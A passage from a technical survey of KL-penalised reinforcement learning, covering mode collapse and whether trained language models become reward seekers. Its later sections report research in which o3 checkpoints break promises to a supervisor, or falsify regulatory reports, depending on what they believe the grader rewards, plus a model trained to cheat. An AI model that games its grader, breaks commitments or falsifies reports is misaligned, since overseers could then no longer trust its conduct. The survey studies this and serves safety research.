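When both answers are correct, a(A) equals a(B), so the more common answer's share grows simply because it is more common. In the toy case where A and B are correct, B starts with 60% of the correct responses. When the model reaches 99% accuracy, B's share has risen to about 83%, and it continues towards 100%. The KL-penalised target would keep it at 60%.

Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable, but their equation describes training on expected reward alone. A KL penalty also pulls the model towards the original proportions, though only weakly when β is small. The exact rate does not carry over to a real language model, which shares its parameters across answers instead of having a separate score for each.

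Their remedy is to divide each reward by the fraction of the current group of samples that gives the same answer. If 12 of 16 correct responses give A and 4 give B, each with a reward of 1, A's reward becomes 1.33 and B's becomes 4. On three puzzle tasks with many valid solutions, the model found 44%, 90% and 61% of the solutions with this method, compared with 16%, 32% and 10% with GRPO. The method needs a way to recognise when two responses give the same answer, which is easy for a puzzle but hard for an essay.

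A fall in entropy does not always mean fewer correct answers. If ρ is the share of correct responses, Huang and colleagues split the model's total entropy into

H = h(ρ) + ρ H(correct) + (1 − ρ) H(wrong),

where h(ρ) is the entropy of the yes-or-no question of whether a response is right, and the other two measure the variety among correct and wrong responses. Wrong responses are usually much more varied. If their entropy is 60 nats and that of correct responses is 20, raising accuracy from 25% to 75% lowers the total from about 51 to 31 nats, even though the correct responses are as varied as before. Developers who watch only the total may try to correct a harmless change.

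This led Huang and colleagues to penalise only changes in the mix of correct responses. In each group, the program measures how much more likely each correct response has become relative to the reference model, and subtracts the group's average. If all of them have become four times as likely, there is no penalty. For any positive β, the best policy under this rule is exactly the restricted reference model, because a model can reach full accuracy with the original mix without any penalty. Under an ordinary penalty, the best policy only approaches the restricted reference model as β falls to zero.

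They trained Qwen3-1.7B on competition mathematics. With a weight of 1, their penalty kept correct responses about as varied as an ordinary KL penalty did with a weight of 0.3, and accuracy was higher. The model trained without any penalty did best on problems similar to the training set but collapsed on Apex 2025, a much harder set.

### Is the objective or the training to blame?

The published version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen et al., 2026) attributes collapse to the objective, regardless of the algorithm. This is convincing for rewards that take many values, such as those from a reward model, because a small β then concentrates the target distribution itself.

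The optimum of the objective is a poor explanation for the fall in pass@k with right-or-wrong rewards. Dymetman's formula gives the optimum a higher success rate than the reference model on each training problem, for any positive β. With β = 0.001, the optimum would almost always solve any problem that the reference model solves even once in 10^100 tries. The optimum therefore has a higher pass@k for every k, and a model that can no longer solve some of its training problems has moved away from the optimum. This guarantee doesn't extend to new problems, because the objective covers only the training prompts.

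The experiment with 1 and 2 supports the same conclusion. All correctly formatted answers had the same reward, so the optimum would have kept the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s. GX-Chen and colleagues say that most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, so some settled on 2, which the starting model gave less often. Random drift, unlike the objective, can explain those runs.

MARA's bonus for rare correct answers changes the target and also works against the feedback loop that Sinha and colleagues describe, so its success in that experiment doesn't show that the old target caused the loss of diversity. Dymetman's three-token model collapsed even with exact gradients, so sampling noise isn't necessary for collapse. Several processes can reduce diversity, and no experiment has yet measured how much each contributes in a large model.

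A developer can tell which problem a model has by comparing the mix of correct answers before and after training. If the mix is unchanged but one answer dominates, the reference model was already one-sided and the target needs to change, as in MARA. If the mix has narrowed, training has missed its target, and better remedies are a stronger penalty on that mix, a different divergence or less noisy updates.

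### When one correct answer is enough

One could argue that losing diversity doesn't matter for questions with a right answer. Someone who wants a theorem proved needs only one valid proof, so a model that always produces the same one has not failed. If a trained model always gave the same correct answer to each problem, its pass@k would be perfect for every k.

The objection holds for variety within a problem that the model has learned to solve. But the fall in pass@256 means that the model solves fewer problems even once in 256 tries, and it has no correct answer to repeat on the problems it has lost. A problem with a 1% success rate is especially vulnerable. A group of eight samples has a 92% chance of containing no correct answer, so the checker usually provides nothing to learn from while updates on other problems keep changing the model. Increasing the group to 32 lowers that chance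 to 72%. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, the same increase slightly improved pass@k, but the starting model still did better when both models had enough tries.

The value of the lost answers depends on whether anyone can find them. In Lean, a computer can check 256 attempts and keep one that works, so a rare proof is as useful as a common one. A person who asks a medical question usually sees one answer and has no checker, so the model with the higher pass@1 would serve them better. In drug design, most candidate molecules fail later tests that the checker does not cover, so chemists need many different ones.

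## Whether the trained model is a conditioned predictor or a reward seeker

On the Bayesian account, training updates a prior on evidence of good behaviour, so the finished model should resemble the pretrained predictor, narrowed to the kinds of text that people approve of. On the reward-maximisation account, training teaches an agent to earn reward, and the result may be a system that predicts what its grader will reward and produces that. The two kinds of model could give the same answers throughout training and still act differently on a task that nobody checks.

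### Fine-tuning as conditioning

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) develops the view of the model as a conditioned predictor. It treats a pretrained language model as predicting what a data-collection process will record, much as another system might predict what a camera will show. To predict well, the model has to infer facts about the world that the text doesn't state. If a prompt describes a researcher starting a project and asks for the outcome a year later, a good prediction depends on what the researcher probably did in between. The prompt serves as evidence about the world, and the output is a sample from the model's predictions given that evidence.

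Hubinger and colleagues count fine-tuning, including reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, as another way to condition a predictive model. The Bayesian derivation supports this for the KL-penalized case. But a developer can condition only on observations, such as annotators' approval of an answer, so the model has to infer whether the answer's author is honest.

A conditioned predictor can act like a reward seeker, because it may predict one. Suppose the reference model's responses to a prompt read like the work of two kinds of writer. In 98% of them the writer tries to answer correctly, and annotators approve of each response with probability 30%. In the other 2% the writer tries to please whoever is grading, and annotators approve of each with probability 90%. Conditioning on approval raises the second writer's share to about 6%. If the reward is the log probability of approval and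 β = 0.1, the approval counts as ten approvals and the share rises to 99.9%. Hubinger and colleagues worry about a related case, in which the model predicts the output of a malign AI system, and they don't think the model would be safe just because it was predicting.

They are also unsure whether prediction is the best framework for models trained with RLHF. Even a pretrained model, they note, could instead be a loose collection of heuristics, an agent pursuing a proxy such as grammatical sentences, or a deceptive agent seeking power, among many other possibilities. They warn that if developers know only that a model was trained on a prediction task, "it could have arbitrary behavior off-distribution". They expect training to produce a true predictor more easily than other kinds of system because prediction is a simple objective. This expectation is a judgement about how networks learn and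 doesn't follow from the Bayesian derivation.

### What the shared objective leaves open

Written out over the training prompts x, the penalised objective is

J(π) = E_x[ E_π[r(x, y)] − β KL(π(·|x) || π_ref(·|x)) ].

The outer average in J covers only prompts that occur in training, so two models that agree on all of those prompts and differ everywhere else get the same score. Training still changes the responses to new prompts, because the network uses the same parameters for all prompts. How those responses change depends on the network and the course of training, neither of which appears in the formula.

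On the training prompts, J determines which mix of responses is best, but not how a system computes it. In the toy case with β = 1, a developer could get that mix without any training by using the rejection sampling described earlier, and the model inside that system would still be the original predictor. A network trained with DPO could produce the same mix, and so could an agent that estimates how the annotator would score each response and randomises in the right proportions. All three reach the maximum of J. Their responses would differ if they were given convincing evidence that the annotator now preferred C, because only the agent would have a reason to change its answers.

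### Reward shapes a model without having to become its goal

In his 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, Alex Turner argued against expecting reinforcement learning to produce models that seek reward. In the basic policy gradient, r ∇log π, reward is a multiplier that sets how strongly an update reinforces the computations that led to a response. The formula doesn't require those computations to be about reward.

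Turner's example is a robot whose trainer rewards it for putting rubbish in a bin. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, quotes the sort of rule it might learn, which is roughly to run a certain grabbing routine when the rubbish detector fires near the centre of view. The robot could later learn that a button delivers its reward and still have no inclination to press it, because training strengthened computations about rubbish. DPO is an even clearer case, because it can reach the same optimum as reward maximisation without ever computing a separate reward for the model to seek.

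Turner's argument shows that reward need not become a model's goal, but it doesn't rule it out. If a model already represents its grader, and thinking about the grader leads to higher-scoring responses, the same updates will strengthen that thinking. Whether this happens in a given training run is an empirical question.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that pursues the grader's approval is hard to distinguish in ordinary tests from one that pursues the developer's intention, because the two behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They change those beliefs and measure how much the behaviour changes.

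The researchers, from OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, fine-tuned the model on synthetic memos, news articles, textbooks and other documents that treat a false claim about the grader's preference as established fact. Stating the preference in the prompt would have been easier, but models often recognise such a statement as a test. For each preference, the researchers generated about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never how AI models behave, so that the model can't simply imitate behaviour described in them.

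A single new belief would be ambiguous. If the documents say that graders reward a certain programming style and the model adopts it, the model may have inferred that users like the style too. Højmark and colleagues therefore teach two opposed preferences at once. In one copy of the model, the grader prefers style f and the developer prefers its opposite, and in a second copy the preferences are reversed. The measure is

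gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the grader prefers the opposite).

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. For most results, the gap is a difference in log-odds rather than in raw rates, because a rate already near 0 or 100% can't move much closer to that limit.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), applies this to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run targeted capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three harmless coding-style choices, six pairings of authorities and two directions. The authorities were the grader, the users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional European law.

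On average across 14 coding tests, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other three. Pairings without the grader changed comparatively little, which suggests that the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to authority in general. The increase was clear on short Python problems and on a test involving a broken promise. It was smaller on two of the other main tests, where it was uncertain or slightly negative for some pairings.

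In a higher-stakes version of the promise test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but can then finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often two checkpoints broke the promise after reading documents about what the grader and OpenAI's leadership wanted.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
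|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it had read any documents. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour, and it then kept its promise nine times in ten, against the leadership's wishes. Its honesty depended largely on what it believed the grader rewarded. The gap widened in the same way in a second test, where the model can avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports.

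### How much the experiment establishes

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, after training one to please the user, one the grader and one the leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority for all three. On the other three tests, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, perhaps because the original model already did. They also tested a version that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on its tasks. On one style choice, it favoured the grader by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a similar pair based on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15.

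Those checks make it likely that the method measures something real, but the evidence about reinforcement learning comes from a single run. The researchers found no adequate alternative explanation for the trend, such as later checkpoints learning better from the documents, though they can't exclude every bias in the documents. They limit their claims to the coding tasks they tested. The checkpoints also lacked the safety training that a released model receives, so the 87% doesn't estimate how often the public version of o3 would break a promise.

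In a first attempt to find the effect in another model, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The effect did not replicate. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways for one null result to show why, but the result is evidence against the idea that this kind of training automatically produces reward-seeking.

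The measurement also can't distinguish an agent from a predictor, because it detects only whether a model's behaviour follows its beliefs about the grader. The conditioned predictor in the earlier example would pass if it had come to predict a writer who tries to please graders. Nor does the measurement separate a model that values approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect some other aim, such as avoiding modification. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least comparably plausible and carry different risks. The o3 results therefore show that the late checkpoint is sensitive to its grader, but they don't identify a goal behind that sensitivity.

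Good benchmark scores don't rule out reward seeking. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, found that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved results on dozens of alignment benchmarks, including in areas outside the training data. But a model that seeks a grader's approval would also do well on a benchmark if it recognised that someone was scoring it.

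### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for explaining why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. *Physics of RL*, an essay built around a toy model, addresses the same question for reward-seeking and hypothesizes that more varied training makes it more likely to emerge.

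A simple model shows why. Suppose a model reasons about its grader in a share p of its attempts at a task. Those attempts earn an average reward of s, and the rest earn l. The expected reward is ps + (1 − p)l, and its derivative with respect to the log-odds of p is

p(1 − p)(s − l).

If p is one in 10,000 and the advantage s − l is 0.5, the push towards reasoning about the grader is 0.00005. With a single task, the model will probably learn the task itself first, which raises l and removes the advantage. If the same million training attempts are split evenly among 1,000 unrelated tasks, each task-specific skill gets only 1,000 attempts of practice. The habit of asking what the grader wants can still benefit from all million if it carries over from task to task.

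In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, the rarer reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more varied training must be for it to dominate. The result assumes that reward-seeking has an advantage on average and that it transfers between tasks at least as well as the skills for doing them directly. But arithmetic and careful reading also transfer between tasks, and a model that gets good enough at them may gain nothing from thinking about its grader.

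### Preference training with a strong penalty

The Bayesian reading is most plausible after a modest amount of preference training under a substantial KL penalty, and the o3 run is far from that setting. How much of the evidence from the run applies there depends partly on the penalty coefficient β, because a strong penalty can keep a rare pattern rare even when it raises the reward. Suppose that one response in 10,000 from the reference model involves reasoning about the grader, and that this always raises the reward from 0 to 1. The penalised optimum multiplies the odds of such responses by e^(1/β). Their share rises to 0.03% with β = 1 and to 69% with β = 0.1. Without a penalty, it approaches 100%.

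Many real runs move further than this suggests. In the summarisation tests in *Beyond RLHF*, the larger model trained with RLHF ended 24 nats from its reference model. A divergence of only 21 nats is enough for a policy to always show a pattern that the reference model shows once in a billion responses. A penalty in the objective is therefore little reassurance unless the divergence stays small.

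The KL penalty also acts only on the model's text. If the grader rewards exactly what the developer wants, a model that seeks the grader's approval can write the same responses as one that shares the developer's aims, and both then have the same KL divergence. The penalty does not apply to prompts outside the training data.

Most preference training teaches a model to choose better among answers it can already write, which may give more protection against reward seeking. *Select and Improve* (2026) distinguishes two effects of reinforcement learning on reasoning, selecting among patterns a model already has and improving those patterns. When a model had learned a mixture of patterns, further training on problems like the ones it already knew brought only selection, while harder problems, with six to nine steps, brought improvement as well. Selection is close to conditioning, so most preference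 training should stay nearer to conditioning than long training on hard problems does. Offline DPO goes further in this direction, since it never reinforces the model's own attempts. If the preferred responses in its dataset contain no reasoning about graders, the loss does not directly reinforce such reasoning.

These are reasons to expect less reward-seeking from ordinary preference training, but they don't measure it. A developer could measure it by running the contrastive test on checkpoints from the same preference-training run at several values of β. If the gap in the grader's favour grew as β fell, with the data unchanged, the penalty would account for some of the reduction in reward-seeking that the Bayesian reading attributes to it.
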